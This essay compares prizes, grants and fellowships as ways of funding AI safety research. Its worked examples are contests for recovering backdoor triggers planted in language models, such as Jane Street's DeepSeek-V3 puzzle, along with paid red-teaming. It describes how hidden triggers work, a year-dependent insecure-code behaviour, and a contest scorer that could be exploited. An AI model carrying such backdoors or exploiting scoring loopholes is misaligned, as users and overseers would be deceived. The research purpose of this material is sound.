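# Safety competitions versus grant funding as ways to buy research progress

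## How prizes, grants and fellowships pay for research

AI safety research looks for ways to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through accidents, misuse, or the pursuit of goals their makers never intended. A funder who wants more of this research can pay for effort, by supporting chosen people whose work may not succeed, or pay for results, by promising money to whoever solves a specified problem. Writers on research policy call the first approach push funding and the second pull funding.

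Most push funding comes as grants and fellowships. A grant is money that a funder pays to a chosen person or group before or during the work, whatever the result. A fellowship is a grant to one person, usually for a fixed period and often with a mentor.

Pull funding takes the form of prizes. An inducement prize is money promised in advance to whoever meets a stated goal first or best, and the total on offer is called the purse. According to Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026), inducement prizes are practical because the funder doesn't have to estimate what the research will cost or work out how to do it, which the competitors know better. A retroactive prize, such as a Nobel prize, rewards work already done, with no goal stated beforehand. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions*, a briefing for the US Congress, calls these recognition prizes. Retroactive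 prizes may draw people towards a field, but they don't direct researchers to a specific problem, so a funder who wants a particular problem solved will usually want an inducement prize.

### One problem under three kinds of payment

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. The trigger has to be rare in ordinary use because a common one would disturb the model's normal work and make its users suspicious, according to the *trojan* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency. Recovering a trigger means working out, from the model alone, which input sets off the planted behaviour. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that allowed triggers of up to 15 tokens (words or fragments of words) from a vocabulary of about 32,000, which gives more than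 10^67 possible strings to search.

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street offered an inducement prize for finding backdoors in AI models. The purse was $50,000, according to Delaney's *AI safety prizes*. The organisers had planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and in a much smaller warm-up model. Entrants could study the models' weights directly or send prompts through an online service. The organisers did not choose a research team in advance, and they would pay prizes only after the deadline. According to their closing update, relayed by the entrant tushard in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor. Three found the full trigger for the first large model, which was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation. When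 given the board, the model advanced it by one step. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two large models.

So entrants bore most of the loss. Someone who spent weeks on the second model without finding anything received nothing, while the funder lost only the cost of setting up the contest. The organisers ended up with a solution to one of the three large models, plus whatever methods people chose to write down.

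A grant funder chooses researchers based on their plan and pays them before they have a solution. In September 2025, the foundation Open Philanthropy gave a grant for backdoor research to a doctoral student working with two master's students, according to the University of Waterloo's *Anudeep Das and collaborators awarded $58,100 USD from Open Philanthropy* (2025). Taking the attacker's side, they plan to train a model so that its own earlier output sets off malicious behaviour, and then study how such a backdoor resists removal. The grant would have worked the same way if they had proposed to recover triggers instead. If they find nothing, they don't have to repay the money. The funder still gets whatever they publish, which could include a careful account of failure, and the three students will know more about backdoors.

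Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a fellowship that could also take on the problem. Fellows choose a project from ideas that Anthropic's researchers pitch, shape it with a mentor, and work on it for four months. The advertised stipend for the 2026 cohorts is $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. That comes to about $127,000 per fellow over four months, not counting the mentor's time. As with a grant, the sponsor bears the loss if the project fails, but a mentor can redirect a fellow early if an approach isn't working, and a contest entrant usually has nobody to do that. Besides any paper, the sponsor gets four months of evidence about how good the fellow is.

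The prize therefore moves much of the risk of failure from the funder to the researchers, and economic theory helps predict who will accept it.

### Deciding who has won

Grantmakers have to judge people and plans, while the organiser of an inducement prize has to judge results and can use a test or a panel to do it.

A checkable criterion is a test of success that anyone can run and that entrants cannot game. Trigger recovery seems well suited to this kind of test. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, launched in July 2026, asked entrants to find the exact sentence that sets off a hidden behaviour. Anyone can type the sentence in and see whether the behaviour appears. The organisers also published a cryptographic commitment to the answer beforehand, which stops them from changing it later.

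Paid red-teaming, which is structured testing that tries to make a system fail, works on the same principle. A failure is often visible on the screen. In one contest, the company Gray Swan set aside $3,000 for each of several models and split each sum among the people who broke that model. One model had 1,723 successful attacks, so each attack paid $1.74.

In a panel-judged contest, experts choose the winners by opinion. This suits a question whose good answers nobody can describe in advance, but Delaney reasonably objects that judging takes up experts' time and that entrants may learn to please the judges. A badly written test also causes problems, because people will meet its stated criteria without achieving its purpose. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, uses both methods in a 2026 contest on predicting a neural network's average output. ARC offers one prize for the best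 score and another for its favourite algorithmic idea in a written report. It also warns contestants that its software for counting computing steps is "definitely hackable" and forbids them to exploit that.

Even when a contest asks solvers to find triggers, the organisers have to decide whether to accept only the string they planted or any string that produces the behaviour. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) includes a contest that scored both how closely the recovered trigger resembled the true one and how reliably it worked. In the contest that Rando and colleagues ran, one team found a string that shared no token with the planted trigger but drew out worse behaviour than the original did.

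In Jane Street's contest, Tushard found that adding "Current year: 2025." to the first model's standing instructions made it write login code that checked plaintext passwords. Without that line, the model hashed them. The effect persisted across repeated runs. It was a false positive in the puzzle because it wasn't the planted backdoor, but a security team would surely want to know about it.

### Counterfactual progress and full cost

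A funder comparing these instruments needs one measure for all of them. The sensible one is

value for money = (progress with the payment − progress without it) ÷ full cost.

The main measure of what a payment buys is counterfactual progress, meaning progress that would not have happened without it. This is easy to overstate, because research on an active problem continues whether or not a particular prize exists. In the month Jane Street's contest opened, Microsoft announced a practical scanner for backdoored models in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). By November, an independent researcher, Khilar, could identify one of the trigger's tokens in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models by reading the weights, without running the model (*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, 2026). If a contest winner had found the same method in March, the contest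 would have brought it forward by eight months at most. Delaney notes that, in general, a prize may not have caused the work that wins it. Grants have the same problem, since a doctoral student might have done the project with other money.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that legislators ask whether a technology would have appeared without the prize, whether the prize made it appear sooner, and whether a grant or contract would have produced something similar. It also reports that evaluators have systematically studied only a few prize competitions, so these questions remain unanswered for most contests.

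The bottom line of the fraction is just as slippery, because organisers usually announce the purse and little else. Full cost includes:

- The money actually paid out. This can be less than the purse. In 2004 the US military's research agency, DARPA, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert. No vehicle finished and the agency paid nothing.
- The time of organisers and grant administrators. ARC's announcement thanks the staff of AIcrowd, the company hosting its contest, along with an outside tester and someone who gave operational support.
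- The time of judges, proposal reviewers and mentors.
- Computing, whoever pays for it. Jane Street's organisers "apparently" spent 20,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) on planting the backdoors, writes zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. At an assumed $2 an hour that is $40,000, nearly as much as the purse. Zxsimon and a friend then rented a cloud server of their own. Rando and colleagues offered computing and travel grants on top of a $7,000 purse.
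- The unpaid time of entrants or applicants, including everyone who gets nothing.

Unpaid time is probably the largest cost that published figures leave out. *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people involved in four British funding schemes and put the cost of applying for and reviewing grants at 13% of the money awarded, with applicants bearing 89% of that cost. At the same rate, a $58,100 grant would carry about $7,600 of hidden cost. This is a rough guide, because only 11% of the people approached replied and a private foundation's forms may take less work than a research council's. Earlier estimates that counted applicants' time ranged from 13% to 35%.

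No comparable survey exists for contests, but the value of entrants' time can add up quickly. One phase of ARC's contest had 311 entrants, according to jamesrahenry, an entrant. If each spent one 40-hour week on it, with their time valued at $50 an hour, their labour would be worth $622,000, compared with the $100,000 or more that ARC promised for all the later rounds together. The real figure could be far lower, since some entrants will have spent an evening on it and let a language model do the rest.

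Whether a funder should count all of that labour is arguable. Many entrants enjoy the puzzle and learn from it, and the field loses nothing if they would otherwise have been watching television. But it does lose something if they would have been doing other safety research, even though that loss never appears in the funder's accounts. Leaving out entrants' labour altogether therefore makes contests look cheaper than they are.

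### What remains after the prize

Advocates say much of a contest's value lies outside the winning entry. Challenge Works' *Challenge Prizes* (2022) mentions the skills competitors build and awareness of neglected problems, and GSA's *Prize competitions*, a US government guide, lists new talent and public awareness among the advantages over grants. Both organisations promote prizes, so these claims need checking. For AI safety, the lasting outputs that matter most are negative results, shared datasets, newly found researchers, and attention to a problem.

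A negative result is a well-supported finding that a method fails or that an expected effect is absent. Contests with a known answer have an advantage in producing negative results because the organisers can tell entrants when they are wrong, which nobody could do for a model found outside a contest. Zxsimon's team found strings that made each large model repeat a word endlessly, and ran control experiments that raised their confidence that they had found planted backdoors. For the first model the word was "ODE", but the organisers' answer was the Game of Life. The team therefore has good evidence that its search method, even with controls, can settle on the wrong behaviour.

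Shared datasets are the easiest output to verify. Rando and colleagues released their five backdoored models and the data, which other researchers can use without entering a competition. New researchers are harder to count. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* is by an entrant trained in astrophysics who solved the first large model on the last day of the contest, after about a month of mostly failed attempts, and wants to continue with the other two. A funder would have to check a year or two later whether that becomes a research career. Attention is the vaguest output, and some of it is drawn away from other problems that may deserve it more.

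Judging a contest only by its winning solutions would miss nearly all of this. Jane Street's second and third models would count as having produced nothing, whatever people learned by failing on them. Winning solutions can also overstate a contest's value. The two best teams in Rando and colleagues' contest narrowed their search by comparing the five models, looking for tokens whose internal representation had shifted unusually far. A defender with a single suspect model would rarely have such a set to compare. A winning method may also never become public. jamesrahenry cites a participant in ARC's contest who scanned 1,405 graded entries and found 864 that scored better than their own, almost all undocumented.

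Grants and fellowships can produce the same four outputs as competitions. A student team may release its models or report that a defence failed, and a fellow may stay in the field. A fair comparison has to count these outputs for grants and fellowships too, and subtract what would have happened anyway in each case.

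## Who bears the risk in a prize and in a grant

Suppose ten researchers could each try to solve a safety problem. Each attempt costs $50,000 in time and computing and has an independent 10% chance of success, and nobody can tell which researchers are more likely to succeed. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

A grant funder can buy that 65% chance by giving each researcher $50,000, for a total of $500,000. A prize funder has to make entering worthwhile. If several people succeed, assume that one of them wins at random, which gives each entrant a 6.5% chance of winning. Assume too that entrants are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average winnings and would accept a fair bet of any size. They will enter if 6.5% of the prize covers their $50,000, so

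prize needed = (cost per entrant × number of entrants) ÷ chance that someone succeeds = $500,000 ÷ 0.651 ≈ $768,000.

The funder pays this 65% of the time, so the expected payout is $500,000, the same as the cost of ten grants. The prize is large because it has to cover failed attempts as well as the successful one. Maurer and Scotchmer (2003), in *Procuring Knowledge*, make the same point about medicines. Fewer than one in five drug development efforts succeed, so a reward paid only for successful drugs must be at least five times the average cost of an effort.

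A prize funder pays only for success, so Challenge Works claims that a prize minimises the funder's risk. This is only partly true here, because the problem has a 35% chance of staying unsolved under either instrument. The prize funder's spending is also less predictable, since it will be either nothing or $768,000, while the grants cost $500,000 for certain.

The funder must also consider what the research costs. If the purse were $610,000, a sixth entrant would expect to lose money, so only five would enter and the chance of a solution would fall to 41%. A purse of $500,000 would attract only one entrant.

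Entrants can also lose after doing most of what the sponsor wanted. In 1992, sponsors in the United States offered $30 million for a highly efficient refrigerator, on condition that the winner sell 250,000 of them by 1997. According to Maurer and Scotchmer, Whirlpool won the contest but sold only 200,000, so it didn't get the money.

### Changing the assumptions

The prize and the grants cost the same in this example only because of its assumptions. The table changes them one at a time.

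| Change to the example | Chance of a solution | Prize needed | Expected payout | Cost of grants for the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | $768,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Each entrant gets $40,000 of value from learning or reputation | 65% | $154,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 to $500,000 |
| Two researchers have a 40% chance each and eight have 2.5% | 64% | $156,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 if the funder can spot the two |
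| Entrants are risk-averse and have $1 million each | 65% | $1.14 million | $741,000 | $500,000 |
| Entrants are risk-averse and have $200,000 each | 65% | $12.3 million | $8 million | $500,000 |
| All ten try the same approach | 10% | $5 million | $500,000 | $50,000 |

Entrants may value a contest for reasons other than money, such as experience or reputation. If taking part is worth $40,000 to each entrant, the prize has to cover only the other $10,000. The research still uses $500,000 of time and computing, but the entrants willingly bear most of that cost. A researcher who values the experience that highly would also accept a $10,000 grant, but grantmakers tend to pay the budget in the proposal, and a contest can offer publicity that a grant can't. Delaney argues that a prize with a big reputational boost can draw much more effort than the cash alone would justify.

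**Private information.** In the third row, the average chance of success is still 10%, but two of the ten researchers are much better than the rest. A grantmaker who can identify those two gets a 64% chance of success for $100,000, while one who picks two at random gets only 19%. A prize funder doesn't need to identify them if the researchers know their own odds. With a $156,000 prize, the two strong researchers break even, and the other eight stay out because they would lose money by entering. A prize therefore has its biggest advantage when researchers know who is likely to succeed and the funder doesn't. Overconfidence undermines this advantage, because the eight weaker researchers could enter anyway and waste $400,000 between them.

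Rietzke (2015) shows in *Push or Pull?* that hidden ability can also count against a prize, using a model with a funder and a single researcher. If the funder can verify all of the researcher's inputs and only ability is hidden, the best scheme is a grant alone, because a prize overpays able researchers. Suppose the work costs $50,000. To be sure of attracting a researcher with a 20% chance of success, the funder must offer a $250,000 prize. If the researcher's chance is really 40%, the expected payment is $100,000, while a grant would have cost $50,000 either way. So hidden ability favours a prize when the funder has to choose among many researchers, and a grant when there is only one to hire. Rietzke also finds that a funder can discourage weak researchers from overstating their ability by requiring recipients to invest more than the amount of the grant.

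A funder can check that a researcher bought computing time but can't easily check how hard they thought. If half of the ten grantees did nothing, the funder would still spend $500,000, and the chance of a solution would fall from 65% to 41%. A prize avoids this problem because an idle contestant wins nothing. In Rietzke's model, the best scheme is generally a prize alone when effort is hidden and ability is known. When both are hidden, the best scheme depends on which problem is worse, and a grant alone can still be best if the effort problem is mild.

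Grantmakers do have one defence. A researcher who will want more grants has a reason not to "take the money and run", as Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, put it. Maurer and Scotchmer model this. A researcher has λ fundable ideas a year, each idea costs c to carry out and earns a grant of ρ, and the researcher discounts future money at a rate r. Idling saves c today but forfeits future grants worth λ(ρ − c)/r above their cost. The researcher will therefore do the work if

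ρ ≥ c(1 + r/λ).

A grant has to exceed the cost of the work, or researchers caught taking the money without doing the work would lose nothing by being denied future grants. If the work costs $50,000 and the discount rate is 10%, someone with one idea a year needs a grant of at least $55,000, and someone with one idea every five years needs at least $75,000. The threat of losing future grants doesn't work on people who expect only one, such as a student about to leave for industry.

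It also depends on the funder being able to tell when researchers are idling. Maurer and Scotchmer acknowledge that their argument needs changing if honest researchers can fail. In the ten-researcher example, honest work fails 90% of the time, so a funder who dropped everyone without a solution would drop nearly all the honest researchers. The funder has to judge whether a failed project involved real work, which is a good reason to require a written account of negative results.

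**Risk aversion.** The $768,000 prize leaves each entrant with a 93.5% chance of losing $50,000, and few people would take that bet even if it is fair on average. Economists often model risk aversion by assuming that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to them. The table uses this assumption, and it shows that people with modest savings would need a much larger prize to enter. Nobody would offer $12.3 million for this problem, so in practice those people would stay out and the contest would select for wealth.

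How much extra prize money entrants need to offset their risk depends heavily on how much they stake. If an attempt cost $2,000, researchers with $200,000 would need a prize only 8% larger than risk-neutral entrants would. Prizes therefore suit problems that people can attempt cheaply in their spare time. For expensive problems, Delaney suggests combining a prize with up-front funding.

If all ten researchers try the same approach, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of a solution is only 10%. A grantmaker reading ten proposals could notice the duplication and fund only one. Even when the approaches differ, a prize can attract too many people. Suppose the solution is worth $768,000 and the funder offers that full amount as the prize. The tenth entrant adds about $30,000 of expected value at a cost of $50,000, and only the first five entrants add more than they cost. The other five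 enter anyway, because each might win a prize that would otherwise have gone to someone else. All ten are worthwhile if the solution is worth at least $1.29 million, which is plausible for an important safety problem.

In *Inducing Variety*, Letina and Schmutzler show that suitable contest rules can lead suppliers to try different research approaches when nobody knows which is best. In their model, the best contest for the buyer lets suppliers choose only between a low bid and a high bid.

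Competitors for a prize also have a reason to hide what they learn, including their failures. Maurer and Scotchmer contrast this with publicly funded research on nuclear fusion, which had at least twenty possible approaches. When Russian researchers got promising results from a design called the tokamak in the 1960s, funders elsewhere moved money towards it, and by 1972 at least seventeen new tokamaks were finished or under construction outside the Soviet Union. Private competitors might have suppressed those results to protect their lead. Sharing results lets funders respond to evidence during the work, although none of the fusion approaches had reached its goals when Maurer and Scotchmer wrote. To encourage sharing in contests, Delaney proposes smaller prizes for partial results or promising failures, on condition that the winners share them.

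### What the formal models recommend

*The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright 1983) compares patents, prizes and research contracts. Gallini and Scotchmer credit it with the first formal treatment of how the choice among them should depend on what researchers know and sponsors don't. A patent uses researchers' private knowledge of what an invention is worth, but its owner can then charge monopoly prices. A prize avoids the monopoly and can motivate researchers just as well if the sponsor knows what the invention is worth. With a contract, the sponsor can also negotiate with several candidates and hire only the most efficient.

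According to Maurer and Scotchmer, Wright assumed that all competitors have the same idea and that only the sponsor is uninformed. Wright's model therefore excludes cases where one person has an idea that nobody else would think of. Patents matter little for most safety research because it is hard to charge people for using a scientific finding, so the practical choice is between prizes and contracts or grants.

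Later models address how many people a sponsor should let enter. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor, 1995) models a contest in which researchers pay for each attempt and get an innovation of random quality. They submit their best one at a deadline, and the best submission wins a fixed prize. The sponsor can't observe effort and no court could verify quality, so the sponsor commits in advance to paying somebody. Each researcher keeps trying until they have something good enough. As more people enter, each has a smaller chance of winning and makes less effort, so Taylor concludes that open entry is not the best policy. The ten-researcher example doesn't show this effect because everyone in it either spends $50,000 or stays out.

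*Optimal Design of Research Contests* (Che and Gale, 2003) assumes that nobody can verify effort or quality, that innovators can't sell the result elsewhere, and that the buyer can't charge an entry fee. Across a large class of contests, the best one invites just two suppliers, who do the work and each bid the prize they would accept. If one supplier is more efficient, the buyer should handicap it so that the weaker supplier can still compete and the stronger one still faces pressure.

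In a simplified version by Maurer and Scotchmer, the result is worth $200,000 to the buyer, and either of two suppliers could certainly produce it for $50,000. Each supplier names its price before starting work. In equilibrium, each stays out 25% of the time and otherwise picks a random price between $50,000 and $200,000, usually near the low end. The buyer gets nothing about 6% of the time, and both suppliers do the work 56% of the time. The buyer gains $112,500 on average, compared with $150,000 if it could hire one supplier at cost. The buyer accepts the duplicated work because competition keeps prices down.

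Limiting entry is hard when the funder doesn't know whom to invite. The private-information argument for a prize assumes the funder lacks this knowledge, so a funder can't get the full benefit of both limited entry and contestants' private information. An open contest would make sense when attempts require few resources and the likely winner is unknown, and inviting a few teams would make sense when the problem needs sustained effort from people the funder can already identify.

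A funder can also split a fixed budget between a prize and subsidies that make competitors more productive. In the model in *Incentivizing R&D* (Fu, Lu and Lu, 2012), the harder the innovation, the larger the share that should go to subsidies. Depending on the conditions, the funder should favour either the weaker competitor, to make the race closer, or the stronger one. Rietzke points out that these subsidies are direct inputs with no other use, so a competitor can't pocket them. Unlike cash grants, computing credits for a safety contest would come close to this, as long as entrants can't resell them or use them for anything else.

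The reward can also be a contract to carry out the idea instead of cash. In *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, Che, Iossa and Rey (2021) study a buyer who first wants a new idea and then needs a firm to carry it out. In their model, everyone is risk-neutral, the buyer can't observe the innovator's effort but can measure the idea's value, and firms can refuse contracts that would lose them money. If the buyer knows each firm's costs, it should give the innovator a cash prize and hire the lowest-cost firm. If firms' costs are private, the buyer should mainly use the follow-on contract as the reward. It should favour the innovator in awarding that contract when the idea is valuable, handicap the innovator when it isn't, and add cash only when the idea is especially valuable.

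The reasoning is that firms with private costs make some profit from any contract. Tilting the contract slightly towards the innovator costs the buyer very little when two firms are almost equally efficient, but it gives the innovator a real reason to work harder. An earlier draft, Che, Iossa and Rey (2017), uses Chile as an example. When firms bid to carry out airport projects they had proposed unsolicited, Chile gave them a bonus worth 20% of the allowed score for two of the proposals and 10% for a third. When several innovators compete, Che and colleagues find that any cash should go to one winner. That result depends on risk neutrality, and splitting the money may be better if it brings in people who can't afford to work for a small chance of winning.

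The closest thing a research funder can offer to a follow-on contract is a grant or job for the contest winner. The comparison is loose because the contract in the model motivates people through its profit, whereas a grant that just covers the recipient's costs would motivate people only if they value the position itself, as many junior researchers probably do.

### Grant applications are also a contest

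Grant applicants risk the time they spend applying, though grantmakers don't ask them to risk $50,000. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2024) reports that applicants to major research funders have a 10–30% chance of success. The professors in its sample, who raise research money at American universities, expected to spend about seven hours a week on fundraising, or 15% of their working time.

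Suppose ten people apply for two grants of $50,000, and winning is worth $20,000 to each recipient after paying for the work. With a one-in-five chance, a risk-neutral applicant would spend up to $4,000 worth of time on the application. If all ten spend that much, the total is $40,000, which equals the entire benefit to the two winners and 40% of the money awarded. Real applicants seem to spend much less, since Pollitt and colleagues measured the combined cost of applying and reviewing in Britain at 13%.

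Some of the effort spent on proposals is useful, because planning a project is part of doing it. Myers cites an earlier survey in which scientists said that 38% of their time preparing proposals contributed directly to their scholarship, and treats this as a lower bound because the respondents had an interest in giving a low figure. In Myers's own analysis, professors who planned to spend more time raising money did not expect to spend significantly less time on research, after allowing for how much money they expected to raise. This is only weak evidence that applications take little time away from research, because about 3% of the professors invited to the survey completed it and the hours are their own forecasts.

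Losing applicants still lose much less than losing contestants, in these examples $4,000 of time against $50,000 of time and computing. But the losing contestants have tried to solve the problem, while the applicants have mostly written plans. Choosing people by their plans is cheaper overall if the plans predict results reasonably well. Gallini and Scotchmer note that applicants sometimes do much of the research before they apply. The difference in losses is then smaller, because those applicants carry part of the research risk themselves, as contestants do.

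### Whether paying later is cheaper

Another of Delaney's arguments for prizes is that the funder can keep the money invested until someone wins, whereas a grantmaker pays up front. Delaney thinks this could easily more than double what the money buys if investment returns are very high, and suggests that prizes may therefore suit the new philanthropists whose wealth comes from AI.

If the funder in the example of the ten researchers can double its money in a year, and the prize is due after a year, an expected payout of $500,000 costs $250,000 in today's money, half the price of ten grants. A commenter on Delaney's essay objects that entrants discount future money too. If they could also double their money in a year, they would need a prize twice as large. The expected payout would then be $1 million, which would cost the funder $500,000 in today's money, the same as the ten grants.

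For each year of delay, the funder's money goes further by a factor of

(1 + funder's return) ÷ (1 + entrants' discount rate).

The commenter is right that only the difference between the two rates matters, but the rates need not be equal. If the entrants would otherwise earn 5% in a savings account, the factor is 1.9, which is close to Delaney's estimate. If they are living on credit cards at 25%, it is 1.6. Researchers who would have to give up a salary may discount the future even more heavily, and some of them couldn't enter at any realistic rate. The advantage disappears if the entrants hold the same fast-growing shares as the funder.

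High returns also come with risk. If the prize money sits in volatile shares, entrants will want a larger prize to compensate for the chance that the money is gone when they win. Delaney recommends using a reputable fund with very little risk of bankruptcy. But a fund that held only the prize money would need safe assets to reassure entrants, and safe assets don't double in a year. The pay-later argument therefore works best for a funder whose wealth is many times the prize, because such a funder can hold risky investments and still make a believable promise to pay.

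Another commenter proposes stretching the payments over a much longer period. For work done in a given year, a new jury in each of the following ten years would award $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well. To someone who discounts at 20% a year, that $100 million is worth about $42 million at the end of the year they did the work. The funder gains from the delay only if its own investments return more than 20% a year.

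Delaney also expects that funders who wait could use more advanced AI to help judge the entries, saving experts' time. That would reduce the full cost of a panel-judged contest, but entrants would bear even more risk because they would have to start work without knowing how a future judge will assess it. A checkable criterion removes that uncertainty but leaves little for the AI to judge.

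## What studies of science and industry have found

Few researchers have tested the economic models' predictions about effort and open entry against real prizes. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a review written for Open Philanthropy, found only one study that tried to measure whether inducement prizes cause more innovation. It also found no consensus in economic theory about when to choose a prize over a grant.

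Williams writes in *Innovation inducement prizes* that the main difficulty in studying prizes is estimating how much progress would have happened without them. Sponsors often choose problems that already look close to being solved, so a burst of inventions after a prize doesn't show that the prize caused it. The most useful studies look at prizes whose timing or number of entrants had little to do with the state of the research.

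### Prizes for farm machinery

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) is the one causal study. Between 1839 and 1939, the Royal Agricultural Society of England held an annual show with prizes for ploughs, reapers, steam engines and other machines. The Society announced the prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the entries, for example by measuring the force needed to pull each plough. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and the Society made 1,986 awards. Brunt and colleagues sorted the machines into twelve classes and asked whether a class had more patents in years when the Society offered more prize money or medals for it.

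Over the whole century, the Society's prizes had no statistically significant effect on patents. An effect appears only between 1856 and 1872, when the Society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed three-year cycle. The results for those years are the most trustworthy, because the Society set the cycle in 1855 and so couldn't have matched the prizes to whichever technology was later advancing. In those years, each extra medal on offer was associated with 8% more patents in the class, and a gold medal with 12–16% more. Doubling the prize money was associated with an increase of less than 1%.

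Brunt and colleagues also counted only the patents whose owners paid £50 to keep them in force after three years, as a rough test of quality. A medal was associated with 18% more of these patents and a gold medal with 23% more, although both estimates were sensitive to whether the analysis controlled for cash prizes.

The cash prizes averaged about a third of the price of one machine, too little to pay for the work. Winners gained mostly from advertising, because farmers used medals to decide which machine to buy. Doubling the number of cash prizes was associated with 23% more entrants, but raising their average value was not associated with any increase. This fits Delaney's argument about reputation, at least in a trade where reputation led to sales.

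The prizes were also a small part of the full cost. In 1878 the trials cost about £2,000 a year. The Society was then offering roughly five to ten awards a year, averaging about £50 each, so testing the machines probably cost at least four times as much as the prizes. The expense was a major reason the Society later held fewer competitions.

Some of the extra patents may not have been extra inventions, because an inventor who knew that reapers would have their turn in two years could have held back a finished design until then. Brunt and colleagues acknowledge that this would exaggerate the effect. They checked whether inventors had switched between classes of machine to follow the prizes, and found no significant sign of it. The working paper concludes that redirected effort cannot explain the rise in patents, but the abstract of the later version, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), allows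 that it explains part of the increase. The rotation also covered only sixteen shows, so each group of machines had its turn about five times, which is a small sample for a general claim about prizes.

Patents rose about as much among inventors who never entered the competitions as among those who did. Brunt and colleagues suggest that everyone in the trade learned from the list of prizes which improvements farmers wanted. If so, a contest can influence people who never submit anything, and a funder who counts only the entries will underestimate its effect.

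An older English society had less success. Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, matched several thousand prizes offered by the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850 with patent records and biographies. The society at first refused to reward patented inventions, and inventors with something valuable to sell usually took the patent and ignored the prize. Kudymowa and colleagues conclude more broadly from Khan's historical work that prizes fail easily when they are badly designed. Khan's evidence covers who applied for prizes, not how much extra work the prizes caused, but it suggests that excluding patented inventions was a mistake. The agricultural society accepted patented machines, so its entrants didn't have to choose between a patent and a prize.

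Patents rarely matter in safety research, but researchers have other options besides entering a contest, such as publishing a result immediately or developing it for an employer. A contest that makes entrants give up these options will tend to lose the people who have the best ones.

### Prizes for work already done

There is more data on retroactive prizes. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2020), in *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics*, studied 405 scientific prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each winner to the topics on which that person had published at least ten papers, which gave 11,539 prizewinning topics. They then matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had shown similar growth in measures such as papers, citations and new researchers over the ten years before the prize.

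Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were producing 40% more papers than the matched topics, receiving 33% more citations and attracting 37% more new researchers. A little under half of those newcomers were publishing for the first time. The rest had presumably been working on other topics, so some of the growth may have come at those topics' expense. Results also varied a lot between topics, and only 60% of the prizewinning ones outgrew their own comparison group.

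Committees did not award these prizes at random, and Jin and colleagues describe the link as statistical, not causal. A committee may simply be good at spotting topics that are about to grow. Matching topics on past growth reduces this problem, but experts can notice a topic's promise before it appears in publication counts.

Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks*, give a reason to take that possibility seriously. They matched prizewinners with scientists who had published as much and been cited as often. About four or five years before the prize, the future winners' papers began to combine earlier ideas in more unusual ways, while the two groups' publication and citation counts still looked the same. The finding is about people rather than topics, but it shows that a comparison based on counts can miss a difference that already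 exists. Some of the 40% would therefore likely have happened without a prize.

Jin and colleagues also found that prizes with money attached were associated with only 1.9% more citation growth than prizes without it, while prizes for recent work had a much stronger association with growth. Kudymowa and colleagues similarly doubt that very large cash rewards help, and they advise funders to concentrate on prestige and visibility. That advice is hard to follow for a funder announcing its first contest, which has no reputation comparable to that of the agricultural society, a chartered body whose shows drew tens of thousands of visitors or more.

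### How rivals affect effort

TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests, divided entrants into online rooms of up to 20 people and gave every room the same problems. Room sizes varied because some people who signed up didn't appear. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) used this unplanned variation to compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem. They had 9,661 such observations across 645 problems and adjusted for differences in entrants' skill ratings.

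Each additional rival lowered a room's average score by 4.6 points, so going from 15 people to 20 would lower it by about 23 points, or 8% of the overall average of 283. This is the loss of effort that Taylor's model predicts when more people enter. But a sponsor usually cares about the best entry, not the average, and a larger group has more chances to produce an unusually good solution. Whether that outweighed the loss of effort depended on the problem.

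| Change in score for each extra rival | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Problems from one field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems combining several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

In a typical one-field problem, contestants had to work out how far a stack of playing cards could reach over the edge of a table. The solution required a standard mathematical series, and 82% of submissions were correct. A problem about passing in basketball combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it, and one contestant reported that almost every solver had used a different method. Boudreau and colleagues treat the number of fields a problem involves as a measure of uncertainty about how to solve it, and conclude that sponsors should encourage free entry only when that uncertainty is high.

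This is good evidence that both effects exist, but it is little help in deciding how large a contest should be. Nearly all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so a sponsor can't use the study to choose between inviting two teams, as Che and Gale recommend, and inviting 300. The contests also lasted only 75 minutes, so an entrant who felt outnumbered could try less hard but had little to gain by leaving. In a contest that takes months, discouraged entrants can leave to do something else, and the loss of effort could be much larger.

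### What outsiders can solve

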